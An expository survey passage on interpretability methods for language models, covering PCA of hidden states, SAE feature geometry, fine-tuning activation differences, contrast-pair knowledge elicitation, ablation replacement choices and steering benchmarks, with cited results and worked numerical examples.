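The circular plots of weekdays and months show a plane that ordinary PCA of all hidden states would probably miss. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found it by first using SAEs to isolate small groups of related directions in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

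1. They compared the SAE's feature directions and grouped those with high cosine similarity. A circle needs at least two dimensions, and an SAE that uses few features at a time tends to cover it with many overlapping ones.
2. For each group, they rebuilt the hidden states from that group's features alone, and left out tokens where none of them was active.
3. They ran PCA on the rebuilt states and looked for structure in several pairs of components.

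In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, one group contained the days of the week, arranged in order around a circle on PC2 and PC3. Another contained the months, also in a circle on PC2 and PC3, and the years of the twentieth century formed a circular pattern on PC3 and PC4. PC1 usually measured intensity, which appeared on the other axes as distance from the centre. Engels and colleagues compare the full shape to a cone. A plot of PC1 and PC2 for the same group would have shown the cone from the side and might have hidden the circle.

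Choosing a group and a pair of axes by eye can introduce selection bias, but PCA isn't given the order of the calendar. Ignoring rotation and reflection, seven items can be arranged around a circle in 360 orders, and 12 items in almost 20 million. The months are therefore very unlikely to appear in the correct order by chance.

The order of the days could still come from simple statistics of text. If the vectors for neighbouring days resemble each other, and Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday, PCA will produce a circle. The circle is then a real property of the hidden states, but the model might not use it.

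Engels and colleagues also tested whether the plane was just two separate features plotted together. In one test, they searched for a rotation that would make the two coordinates independent, as latitude and longitude might be. For the days, the coordinates still shared about 0.95 bits of information at the best rotation. In the other test, they searched for a line through the plane with most points very close to it, which would suggest features that are never active together. The best narrow band contained 47.5% of the points. On both tests, the days looked less like two separate features than typical groups did.

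Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day falls a given number of days after another. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B supported the claim that these models compute with the circles. The interventions did not include GPT-2, so they are not direct evidence that it uses the circles in its plots. A shape that appears in a plot may play no part in the model's computation. Hanna and colleagues, whom Engels and colleagues cite, had earlier found a U-shaped arrangement of the numbers 0 to 100 and concluded that it had no causal role.

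### A model and its fine-tuned copy

Comparing two models on the same text keeps the topic, length, wording and final token identical, so any difference in activations must come from the change in weights. It can still be hard to tell what the change means.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject such as false facts about baking, risky financial advice or a game with a secret word. These were based on seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of unrelated text. At the middle layer, they subtracted the original's hidden state from the fine-tuned model's, then averaged the differences separately for each of the first five token positions.

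#### Size

The length of an individual difference shows how far training moved that hidden state, but not whether hidden states from different texts moved in the same direction. The length of the average difference is more useful for that than the average length. Suppose two fine-tuned models both have differences of length 10 on every text. The first model's differences are all the same vector, so their average also has length 10. The second model's differences point in random directions, so their average over 10,000 texts has a length of only about 0.1. A plot of mean lengths would not distinguish the models, even though only the first has a constant shift. Centred PCA would remove that shift, which is what Minder and colleagues wanted to study.

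A larger difference is not necessarily easier to interpret either. For some models, the researchers also measured the difference from a base model without chat training. This difference was substantially larger because it included the effects of chat training, but using it did not significantly change how well an automated investigator identified the narrow subject.

#### Direction and content

Two fine-tuned models with similar directions may have had similar training, but the similarity doesn't show what the directions represent. Minder and colleagues used several methods to find out.

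The first, called Patchscope, inserts the average difference into a model as if it were a token's hidden state, in a prompt designed to make the model repeat that token. The words the model predicts suggest what the direction represents. For the model trained on false baking facts, these words included "Culinary" and "masterful". At the best of the five positions, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training subject, depending on the model.

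The researchers then steered each fine-tuned model by adding the average difference while it answered unrelated prompts. The steered answers resembled the model's fine-tuning data. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model fine-tuned to express a love of cats wrote "a cozy cat coffee".

To reduce the risk of reading too much into such examples, the researchers gave the evidence to GPT-5 and asked it to identify the training. Another language model graded its answers from 1 to 5. An answer generally had to identify the broad subject to earn a 2, and include details to earn a higher grade.

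| Information available to GPT-5 | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The last row matters because an investigator might guess the subject from ordinary conversation. The activation differences added a lot for most kinds of training, but not for the secret-word game, where the models openly revealed what they were doing.

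#### Whether the models use the difference

The final test replaced part of the fine-tuned model's hidden state with the original model's value:

$$\tilde h = P\,h_{\text{original}} + (I - P)\,h_{\text{fine-tuned}},$$

where $P$ keeps only the component along the average difference and $I - P$ keeps everything else. In all three models tested, the replacement made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data. In two of them, it improved predictions on ordinary web text, as one would expect if the shift is a form of overfitting. The third, from the Gemma family, became slightly worse on web text, but by an amount similar to the baseline.

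Minder and colleagues built that baseline from differences between a model's own hidden states at randomly chosen tokens. Random vectors would have been too easy a comparison, because the model may be insensitive to most of them.

These differences were readable partly because every fine-tuning example shared a subject. The researchers also tried mixing web text into the training data for false facts. Adding one web document for every ten fine-tuning documents greatly weakened the trace, and with equal numbers of each, the investigator's average grade did not exceed 2 in any setting. The mixing also made one model learn the false facts less well, but this loss was much smaller in the other two. Training can therefore change what a model has learned without leaving a readable average difference. Chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace.

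## Experiments where the content is known in advance

When a plot shows no trace of a property, the model may not represent it, or the plot may fail to show it. Researchers can remove this ambiguity by fixing the content in advance. They train a network to compute chosen properties of its input, or plant a known word in a language model's prompts, and then check whether PCA or another summary reveals that content. If the network demonstrably computes a property, its absence from the plot is a limitation of the plot.

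### One easy property and one hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small MLP to report two yes-or-no properties of a string of bits. The easy property is the value of one bit. The hard property is whether the sum of four other bits is odd, so knowing three of them doesn't help you guess the answer. The remaining bits are noise. Both answers come from a linear readout of the last hidden layer, which has 64 entries, so the two properties play the same role there.

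After training, the network reported both properties perfectly on inputs it had not seen. To measure how strongly the last hidden layer represents each one, Lampinen and colleagues used linear regression to predict the hidden states from the property's value alone. For a property that is true of half the inputs, the share of variance this accounts for is

$$R^2 = \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2/4}{\text{total variance}},$$

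where $\delta$ is the average hidden state for "yes" minus the average for "no". Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, a follow-up written for neuroscientists, give the shares as over 50% for the easy property and around 5% for the hard one.

Accuracy can be equal despite a tenfold gap because the readout can amplify a small signal. Suppose the "yes" and "no" states are 6 units apart for the easy property and 2 units apart for the hard one, in perpendicular directions. The easy property then contributes 9 units of variance and the hard one contributes 1. If the readout multiplies the smaller gap by 3 and leaves the larger one alone, both answers have a score gap of 6.

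Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the network uses both directions. Moving the hidden states along the easy property's $\delta$ could flip the network's answer about that property for every input without changing any answer about the hard one. Moving them along the hard property's $\delta$ could flip every hard answer without changing any easy one, unless the move was extremely large. The hard answers flipped after much smaller moves than the easy ones did, as expected from the variance shares, because a tenfold difference in variance makes the hard property's $\delta$ about 3.2 times shorter.

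### What PCA and similarity measures miss

On a plot of PC1 and PC2, the hidden states formed two clusters that matched the easy property, and each cluster contained a mix of both values of the hard property. Someone who saw only this plot might conclude that the network only copied one input.

The hard property appeared on PC3. When the researchers trained networks on two, three and four easy properties, it moved to PC4, PC5 and PC6. A plot of any fixed number of top components would miss the hard property if the network computed enough easy ones. A network that computes hundreds of properties could have important ones in much lower-ranked components.

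When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two components of one network's hidden states, its accuracy was still perfect on the easy property but at chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard property stayed at chance until they kept at least four components. When they instead removed the leading components, accuracy on the easy property fell first.

The nonlinear method t-SNE showed the hard property somewhat more clearly than the first few principal components did. It is designed to keep neighbouring points together instead of preserving the directions of greatest variance. With four easy properties, however, the hard one would still have been difficult to notice without labels on the points.

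The same problem affects comparisons between networks. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between a network's hidden states for every pair of inputs, then correlates these distances with those from another network. The networks' hidden states can differ in size, which is why neuroscientists also use RSA to compare models with brains.

In the earlier example, two inputs that differ only in the easy property have a squared distance of 36, and two that differ only in the hard property have a squared distance of 4. If both properties are balanced and independent, the squared distances have a correlation of about 0.99 with those of an ideal network that computes only the easy property, and 0.11 with those of one that computes only the hard property. RSA would therefore make the network look as if it barely computes the hard property, even though it computes both.

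The trained networks showed this pattern too. Some networks that computed the same hard properties even looked less similar to each other than to networks that computed only easy ones. Cosine distance, which ignores the norms of the hidden states, gave similar results.

### Why the shares are unequal

The easy property takes up a larger share of the variance partly because the network learns it first. The network learns it almost at once, and a linear probe could already read it from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard property first and added the easy one later, the gap narrowed, but the easy property still had the larger share.

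Another cause is that a network can represent a hard property in more ways than an easy one. Four binary inputs have 16 possible patterns, eight of them with an odd sum. The hidden states for these eight can differ in many directions, as long as the readout can separate them from the even ones. The regression on the hard property attributes only the average gap between odd and even to that property, although the other differences may be steps in the same computation.

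To include those differences, the researchers gave each of the 16 patterns its own label and repeated the regression. This alone left a large gap, but when they also trained on the hard property first, the gap disappeared, and the hard property was sometimes slightly ahead. The correction requires knowing exactly which inputs matter, and researchers seldom know this for a language model.

The easy property's variance also kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while accuracy on the hard property was rising fastest. So the variance along a direction can grow during training even when the network is no longer learning the property that direction represents.

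Rare properties, which were true of 10% of the inputs, had smaller shares of the variance than equally difficult common ones, which were true of half. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the network learns common properties earlier because they affect more of its training updates. But a rare property also contributes less variance even when its "yes" and "no" states are as far apart as a common property's, which may explain part of the difference.

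### Transformers and image models

Properties also accounted for unequal shares of the variance in small encoder-decoder transformers that produced their answers one at a time, but difficulty was not always the main cause. When the inputs were strings of letters, simpler properties generally accounted for more of the variance just before each answer, and so did properties that the model had to report earlier in its output.

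When the inputs were strings of nested brackets, nesting depth accounted for the largest share of the variance in the encoder, while the type of the first bracket, a much simpler property, accounted for the largest share near the output. For simple English sentences, the identity of a noun accounted for much more of the variance near the output than whether it was singular or plural. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a property with many possible values needs many separate outputs, which may explain this difference.

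In image models, the property that was easiest to learn did not always have the largest share. Colour was easier to learn than shape, and it had the largest share in ordinary convolutional networks. But shape had the largest share in ResNets, which add each block's output to a running sum as transformers do. When the images contained extra objects, colour and texture overtook shape in ResNets too. Even in simple MLPs, some training algorithms reversed the usual order when combined with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

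So you can't correct for the bias by assuming that easy properties always look too large. A safer conclusion is that variance depends on many things besides a property's role in the output.

### PCA on contrast pairs

A related problem arises when researchers use PCA to find out what a language model knows. Labels are a poor guide to this because they record what people believe, and some questions have no reliable labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) therefore proposed methods, including one based on PCA, that need no labels for training. They start from contrast pairs, which are two copies of a question with opposite answers.

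1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record a hidden state for each.
2. Subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state, then divide each set by its standard deviation.
3. Subtract each normalised "No" state from its "Yes" partner and run PCA on the differences.
4. Put questions with a positive PC1 coordinate in one class and the rest in the other.

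Because the sign of a component is arbitrary, researchers still need some labels to decide which class means "yes".

The main method in the 2022 paper, contrast-consistent search (CCS), replaces PCA with a probe that gives each text a probability of being true. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities for the two copies of a question, training minimises

$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

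The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small if one of them is close to 0. The idea was that a model's knowledge should satisfy both conditions, while few other features would.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any division of the questions into two groups can satisfy these conditions perfectly. Suppose half the questions contain the word "Banana". Set $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ for those questions, and reverse the values for the rest. Both terms are then zero for every question, although the probe detects only whether the word is present. The proof does not show that training will find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

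### Planted words and opinions

The main experiments used film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Each contrast pair consisted of two copies of a review, one labelled positive and the other negative. With ordinary prompts, PCA and the other unsupervised methods classified the reviews well. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of both copies for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, while PCA separated the two words with high accuracy. CCS's results depended on its random starting point, and many of its probes separated the words perfectly.

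At first sight this is puzzling, because both copies in a pair contain the same word, so anything the word adds equally to both should cancel when one is subtracted from the other. The word must therefore change the effect of the answer. Ignoring the division by the standard deviation, a simple model of the difference for review $i$ is

$$\delta_i = c + \tau_i\,t + s_i\,b.$$

Here $c$ is the average effect of changing the answer, $\tau_i$ is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and $s_i$ is +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". Normalisation removes $c$. If $t$ and $b$ are at right angles and the words are assigned at random, PC1 points along the longer of the two.

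Suppose $t$ has length 2. If $b$ has length 3, PC1 follows the word and explains 69% of the variance, but classifies only 50% of the reviews correctly. If $b$ has length 1, PC1 follows the reviews and classifies all of them correctly. The model represents the reviews equally well in both cases, but a small change in the distractor can lower the method's accuracy from 100% to chance.

Chinchilla's hidden states fit this account. On a plot of their first three principal components, they grouped mainly by word and more weakly by review. Farquhar and colleagues report that a classifier trained with labels worked well in all their experiments.

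In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Her opinion was a strong cue because the prompt also described her as an expert whose answers everyone copies. An instruction-tuned model gave a similarly clear result only when Alice repeated her view several times.

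This doesn't show that the model represents Alice's beliefs, because a direction that only detects repetition would also predict her opinion perfectly. If Alice says "positive", only the copy that ends in "positive" repeats her word, and if she says "negative", only the other copy does. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that repetition could explain the result.

PCA was more robust when the opinion was implicit. In this test, the model had to identify the topic of a text, and the examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes made the same mistake about companies, while PCA remained accurate. But a plot of the first three components showed four clusters, split both by the topic choice and by whether the text was about a company, so a slightly stronger distractor might have changed the result.

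PCA results can also vary with the prompt when there is no planted distractor. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, PCA did poorly with a standard prompt. When the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally, PCA did better, and true and false answers formed clearer clusters. The instruction may have changed what the model computed, not just how visible it was. Either way, someone who tried only the standard prompt would have underestimated what PCA could find.

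### Later tests

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains the failure in similar terms. Normalisation removes the most prominent contrast, the difference in wording between the two answers, but the next most prominent may not be knowledge. The paper proposes normalising within clusters of similar hidden states. In the model above, normalising the "Banana" pairs separately from the "Shed" pairs would remove $b$ and leave $t$. The method depends on the choice of clusters, because clusters that matched the correct answers would remove $t$ instead.

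More recent methods have a related weakness. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested its own method on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model would not otherwise judge poems this way, and the method did no better than random guessing. The researchers designed the task to be impossible, so the result shows a limit of the approach but isn't evidence that it fails on ordinary tasks.

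*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) compared several kinds of distractor. Changing the punctuation or grammatical tense of school-level mathematics problems had little effect. Most methods stayed within 5 percentage points of their original accuracy when the punctuation changed, and within 2 when the tense changed. Sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, was more disruptive, and the paper suggests that this is because models represent it more prominently.

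The paper also tested a naturally occurring distractor. Claims in LIAR, a dataset of political statements, have both a political leaning and a degree of accuracy. Even when the prompt was about accuracy, almost every method's predictions matched political leaning better than accuracy. The exception was an ensemble of PCA probes, which suggests that the information about accuracy was available but a single probe often picked up the wrong contrast.

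### Structure in the data and features of the model

In all of these experiments, a summary could miss something the network computes. It could also reflect patterns in the hidden states that come from the data and play no part in the network's computation.

Suppose a network receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and computes $3x + 5y$. Its hidden state is the pair $(x, y)$. In every example in the dataset, $y$ equals $x^2$, so the inputs include (−2, 4), (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), and a plot of the hidden states shows a parabola. The network never uses this relation between $x$ and $y$. Given the pair (1, 4), which is not on the curve, it correctly returns 23. A researcher who saw only the plot might wrongly infer that the network has learned to square numbers.

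Real text has more regularities of this kind than a model of finite size can use. Since hidden states are transformations of the text, many of the unused regularities will remain in them. Describing everything in the hidden states could therefore be harder than describing what the model does.

A network can also create unused structure while computing something useful. Suppose a network approximates $x^2$ by adding up the outputs of ten simple units that each respond differently to $x$. The outputs form a ten-dimensional hidden state, but the answer depends on only one direction in it. PCA does not show which direction that is. Similarly, in Lampinen and colleagues' MLP, the two answers depend on at most two directions in the 64-dimensional last hidden layer.

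One solution is to use information about the next step. The gradient of the answer with respect to the ten entries always points along the direction that the final layer reads, so PCA on the gradients would find that direction. This example doesn't need the gradients, because one could read the direction from the final layer's weights. Both methods would be less straightforward in a language model, because many computations share the same dimensions and later blocks are nonlinear.

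Because of these examples, some researchers argue that methods that study one layer's hidden states in isolation tend to find features of the activations rather than features of the model. Others often reply that researchers can often distinguish the two by intervening on the hidden states. In the parabola example, moving a hidden state off the curve changes the answer exactly as it would if $x$ and $y$ were unrelated, which shows that the curve itself has no special role.

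Interventions have limits too. Intervening on a direction close to the one the model uses, but not identical to it, can produce much the same effect. It is also often unclear what the output should look like after an intervention. Lampinen and colleagues add that researchers usually choose what to intervene on by looking at PCA, regressions or clusters, so they may never test a low-variance property that those methods miss. A strong intervention on one feature may also overwhelm others that normally contribute, making that feature look like the only cause.

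Another reply is that hidden states are still a good place to start. They contain the information later layers need for the current prediction, in a much smaller space than the weights. They also connect the model to its inputs. Someone who knew all the weights of a classifier could tell that it separates A from B, but would need examples to learn what A and B are.

The counterargument is that having all the information in one place does not make it easy to interpret. The raw entries of a hidden state are also complete, but they don't explain what it represents. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each intermediate result carries information but looks meaningless without the key. Calculating this way is very slow, which may be one reason to expect trained networks to use simpler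 formats.

### From toy tasks to large models

The MLP experiment disproves the rule that a property with little variance must be unimportant, since a counterexample in a network of any size is enough. But toy tasks cannot show how often the rule fails in large language models.

The toy tasks use properties that are independent and equally important, while properties of real text are correlated and some matter much more than others. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study of image classifiers trained on natural photographs, in which simpler features tended to be both easier to learn and more important to the network's decisions. If the same is true of language models, variance may be a better guide to importance in them than it was in the MLP. However, the bias was somewhat larger in deeper MLPs, and the researchers warn that much larger models might have different biases.

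*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* reports that, in six trained language models from three families, predicting the next token required 70% to 90% of the residual stream's dimensions, and a dimension's variance did not predict whether it was needed. A fourteenfold increase in model size did not weaken this result. The result concerns next-token prediction as a whole, so a particular property, such as sentiment, could still lie along a high-variance direction.

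*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) applies the same reasoning to models that learn a fact in one language but fail to recall it in another. It proposes that the language of a text will dominate the hidden states if the language is easy to recognise and helps to predict the answer. If so, a plot of multilingual prompts might separate English from French much more clearly than it separates topics, even for a model that handles the topics well.

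*Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a way to compare such properties in trained models. The method predicts the hidden states from many known properties together, then leaves out one at a time and measures how much the error increases. This separates correlated properties better than regressing on each alone. In a model of spoken language, for example, the speaker's identity might be easier to decode than the speech sounds but contribute less to the hidden states. The method can only compare properties that the researcher includes. Because it measures variance, it would also still give a low score to the hard property in the MLP.

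The results with planted words apply to real data in a more limited way. Few real datasets have an unrelated word at the end of every prompt, and Farquhar and colleagues chose their distractors to be prominent, so we can learn little from these experiments about how often PCA goes wrong on ordinary prompts. But political leaning had a similar effect in LIAR, where it was not planted. A researcher using PCA to look for knowledge also has no list of the contrasts in the data, and often has no reliable labels that would reveal a mistake.

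## What changes when components are removed or rescaled

Ablation and other edits to hidden states can show whether a model uses something in them, which a plot cannot. Removing a coordinate always means replacing it with another number, so how to interpret a change in the output depends on the number chosen.

Suppose a coordinate averages 50 and ranges from 48 to 52 across texts. Setting it to zero moves every hidden state by about 50 units, so any damage may occur only because later layers depend on a value near 50. Setting it to its average moves each state by at most 2 units and removes only the differences between texts. A researcher can also copy the value from another input, which guarantees that the model can produce it.

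### Deleting PC1

Delisle and Tan replaced the PC1 coordinate of every hidden state at the middle layer of eight models with either its average over all tokens or its average at the same position in other texts. They measured the loss on Wikipedia text, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token (lower is better). The table shows the loss of the unchanged model and how much each edit added to it. The last two columns show the effect of removing PC2 or a random direction.

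| Model | Unchanged loss | PC1 at overall mean | PC1 at position mean | PC2 removed | Random removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.929 | +0.799 | +0.004 | +0.290 | +0.009 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.975 | +0.223 | +0.079 | +0.022 | +0.011 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.149 | +0.545 | +0.143 | +0.025 | +0.013 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.968 | +0.411 | +0.303 | +0.078 | +0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.600 | +2.010 | 0 | +0.147 | −0.001 |
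| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.578 | +5.865 | +1.859 | −0.003 | +0.007 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.004 | +0.184 | +0.003 | −0.023 | +0.001 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.759 | +0.330 | +0.002 | −0.094 | 0 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, setting PC1 to its overall mean raises the loss from 2.600 to 4.610. The geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls from 7.4% to 1.0%. But setting PC1 to its mean at each position leaves the loss at 2.600.

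The two results differ because PC1 in this model mainly separates the start marker, which has massive activations, from all other tokens. Replacing PC1 values with the overall mean removes the start marker's massive activations, so later attention blocks lose their usual sink. Replacing them with the position mean preserves the massive activations, because the mean at the first position is the start marker's normal value. That mean comes from other texts, so it contains no information about the current one.

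PC1 is therefore essential to how Llama works, but its exact value contains almost none of the text-specific information the model needs to predict the next token. GPT-2 and the two Gemma models give nearly the same result. The lack of text-specific information also explains why PC1 can be close to useless for predicting topic or sentiment even though deleting it does so much damage.

#### The harder case of Qwen

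In Qwen-2.5-7B, using the overall mean raises the loss from 2.578 to 8.443, while using the position mean raises it to 4.437. The increase is about two-thirds smaller with the position mean, but the typical probability of the correct token still falls from 7.6% in the unchanged model to 1.2%.

One likely reason is that Qwen's sinks are not all at the first position. About 1.9% of its tokens had very large norms, but only about 1.3% of tokens are first tokens. Suppose one text in 100 has a sink at position 10 with a PC1 coordinate of 3,000, and the coordinate at that position is 0 in the other texts. The position mean is then 30. Replacing each coordinate with this mean subtracts 2,970 from the sink and adds 30 to every ordinary token at that position.

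The remaining damage could come from the loss of those later sinks, from the unusual values at ordinary tokens, or from text-specific information in PC1. Only the last would make PC1 informative about meaning. A more precise test would use one average PC1 value for sinks and another for ordinary tokens, so that sinks stayed sinks and ordinary tokens stayed ordinary. If the loss then returned to 2.578, the model would depend on PC1 to distinguish sinks from ordinary tokens, but not on each token's exact PC1 value. Pythia-6.9B is also worth testing this way, because the position mean repairs only about a quarter of its damage.

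#### The comparison directions

Removing a random direction has almost no effect, but this is a weak comparison because it usually changes a hidden state much less than removing PC1, which can move a sink token's hidden state by thousands of units. The table therefore shows that the models depend on PC1's normal values, but it doesn't show that they are more sensitive to PC1 per unit of change.

Removing PC2 lowers the loss in both Gemma models, most clearly in the larger one, where it falls from 2.759 to 2.665. PC2 therefore affects the models' output, but on this text it makes their predictions slightly worse.

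### Removing PC1 earlier in the network

Deleting a component at the middle layer can only show what later layers use. Delisle and Tan also removed the PC1 direction from the output of a single early MLP block. In some runs, they restored the original PC1 coordinate at the middle layer.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing PC1 from the MLP output in the second layer raised the loss from 2.600 to 10.910. Restoring PC1 at the middle layer reduced the loss only to 10.819. By then, the layers in between had processed the text without it, and their outputs were wrong in other directions too. The fourth layer of Qwen-2.5-7B gave a similar result, but in its fifth layer, removing PC1 raised the loss only from 2.579 to 2.703, and restoring it later brought the loss back to 2.581.

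In GPT-2, by contrast, removing PC1 from either of the two early MLP outputs that contribute most to it did not raise the loss. Other blocks may have supplied enough of PC1, so the result for a single block doesn't show that the model can do without it.

### How the replacement changes the answer

The choice of replacement also affects which SAE features look important. Delisle and Tan replaced each feature's activation with random values taken from other tokens, then ranked the features by how much the loss increased. When they replaced activations at every token in GPT-2, only 4% of the top 50 features reappeared in an SAE from another training run. When they replaced only nonzero activations, and only with other nonzero values, 83% reappeared. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 8% and 96.5%.

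Both procedures replace a feature with values it really takes, but they test different things. The first can switch a feature off at a sink or on at an ordinary token, while the second changes only how strongly the feature is active.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of methods that locate the parts of a model responsible for a task, found a similar dependence. In one task, GPT-2 had to choose which of two names completes a sentence. A perfect score was 0, and a random choice of connections scored 0.75. An efficient method for rating connections between blocks scored 0.03 when it used values from a paired input and 0.29 when it used average values. But the benchmark's own evaluation also used values from paired inputs, which favours methods that do the same.

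#### Components that cancel

Removing components one at a time can mislead when they cancel each other. Suppose an SAE rebuilds the state (100, 0) by adding (50, 30) and (50, −30). Removing the first feature leaves (50, −30), which has an error of 30 along the second axis, where the original state was zero. Removing both features would leave no error along that axis. The damage came from breaking the cancellation, but a researcher might conclude that the model needs the second coordinate.

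For each of the 50 most damaging SAE features in Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan removed either the part along PC1 or the part outside it.

| Part removed | Increases in loss, one feature at a time, added up | Increase in loss, all 50 together |
|---|---|---|
| Along PC1 | 0.276 | 4.433 |
| Outside PC1 | 5.072 | 1.982 |

The features' parts along PC1 seem almost irrelevant when removed one at a time, but together they matter more than the parts outside PC1. Removing one feature removes only a fraction of the component along PC1 but can leave a large error in other directions, while removing all 50 removes most of that component and lets many of those errors cancel.

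### Keeping the leading components

Another test keeps the leading components and discards the rest. When this was done to Lampinen and colleagues' small network, it could no longer answer the hard question but still answered the easy one perfectly. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* suggests that language models also need many low-variance dimensions.

SAE reconstructions preserve PC1 almost exactly but lose much more of the rest of the hidden state. Delisle and Tan's standard SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B missed less than 0.04% of the variance, but replacing the model's hidden states with the SAE's reconstructions still raised the loss by 0.115. A second SAE, which left PC1 unchanged and reconstructed only the rest, raised the loss by 0.065.

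The SAE trained on whitened data explained less of the total variance than the standard SAE, but its error outside PC1 was smaller. Its reconstructions preserved the model's predictions better, giving a loss of 2.465 compared with 2.505 for the standard SAE.

#### Changing "is" to "are"

Average loss does not show what low-variance directions do, so Delisle and Tan tested one specific function, subject-verb agreement. In pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, they copied the values of five SAE features from one sentence to the other. An edit succeeded if it switched which verb the model gave higher probability, "is" or "are". As a control, they copied values from a sentence where only a noun other than the subject had changed number, which should not affect the verb.

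Edits to five features chosen from the 50 most damaging never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. Excluding features substantially aligned with PC1, then choosing from the 50 most damaging of the rest, raised the success rates to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%, respectively. Doubling the size of these edits raised the rates to 49%, 73% and 47%. Edits to five randomly chosen features had no effect in any of the three models.

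The successful features lay almost entirely outside a direction that contains at least 96% of the variance in each of these models. In GPT-2, removing one of the 50 remaining features increased loss by 0.013 on average, compared with 0.097 for one of the original 50. So features with small effects on overall prediction can control a particular grammatical choice. The low success rates at normal strength suggest that the five features were only part of what determines the verb, at least in GPT-2 and Qwen. In Gemma-2-2B, where PC1 is less dominant, the edits worked about 65% of the time with either set of features.

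### PCA for detection and steering

If the leading component of a set of hidden states represents a concept, it should help detect that concept in new text, and adding it to hidden states should make the model write about the concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses for 500 concepts, in two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

For each concept, the study used 72 texts that expressed it and 72 that did not. It computed PC1 from the hidden states of the first group, after subtracting that group's average. For detection, it projected the hidden states of new texts onto this direction. For steering, it added a multiple of the direction to the hidden states while the model answered ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score is the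 harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0.

Detection scores in the table are AUROC values. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
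| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PC1 of paired differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PC1 | 0.652 | 0.105 |

PC1 detected concepts better than chance, which Wu and colleagues consider impressive for a method that does not learn from labels. But it scored far below the mean difference, and even a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. Its steering score was less than half that of the mean difference and about an eighth that of prompting.

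The way Wu and colleagues computed PC1 partly explains this. Centring removes whatever all the texts in a group share, which may include the concept itself. However, they found no significant difference when they used both groups of texts, so the concept was probably seldom the largest source of variance there either. The sign of PC1 is also arbitrary, so some components may have pointed away from the concept and lowered the averages.

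The linear probe's results suggest that detection should not be used as evidence of control. The probe detected concepts almost as well as the mean difference but was slightly worse than PC1 at steering. Similarly, using labels to choose SAE features raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the low ranking of SAEs and argues, using AxBench's ratings in Gemma-2-9B, that they can outperform simple baselines. That argument doesn't affect the comparison between PC1 and the mean difference.

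### PCA for locating variables

Mueller and colleagues tested whether researchers could find and change a specific intermediate variable in a model's computation. For example, adding 17 + 25 requires carrying a one, but adding 30 + 47 does not. If the researcher has found the part of the hidden state that represents the carry, copying it from the second input to the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. Copying the whole answer would instead give 77. The score is the percentage of such edits that produce the predicted output.

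The table compares four ways of dividing up the hidden state. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains directions to make the edits succeed. The other three methods use a trained mask to select useful entries, principal components or SAE features. Each cell gives the average score over layers, followed by the score at the best layer. The multiple-choice questions come from ARC (Easy), a set of school science questions.

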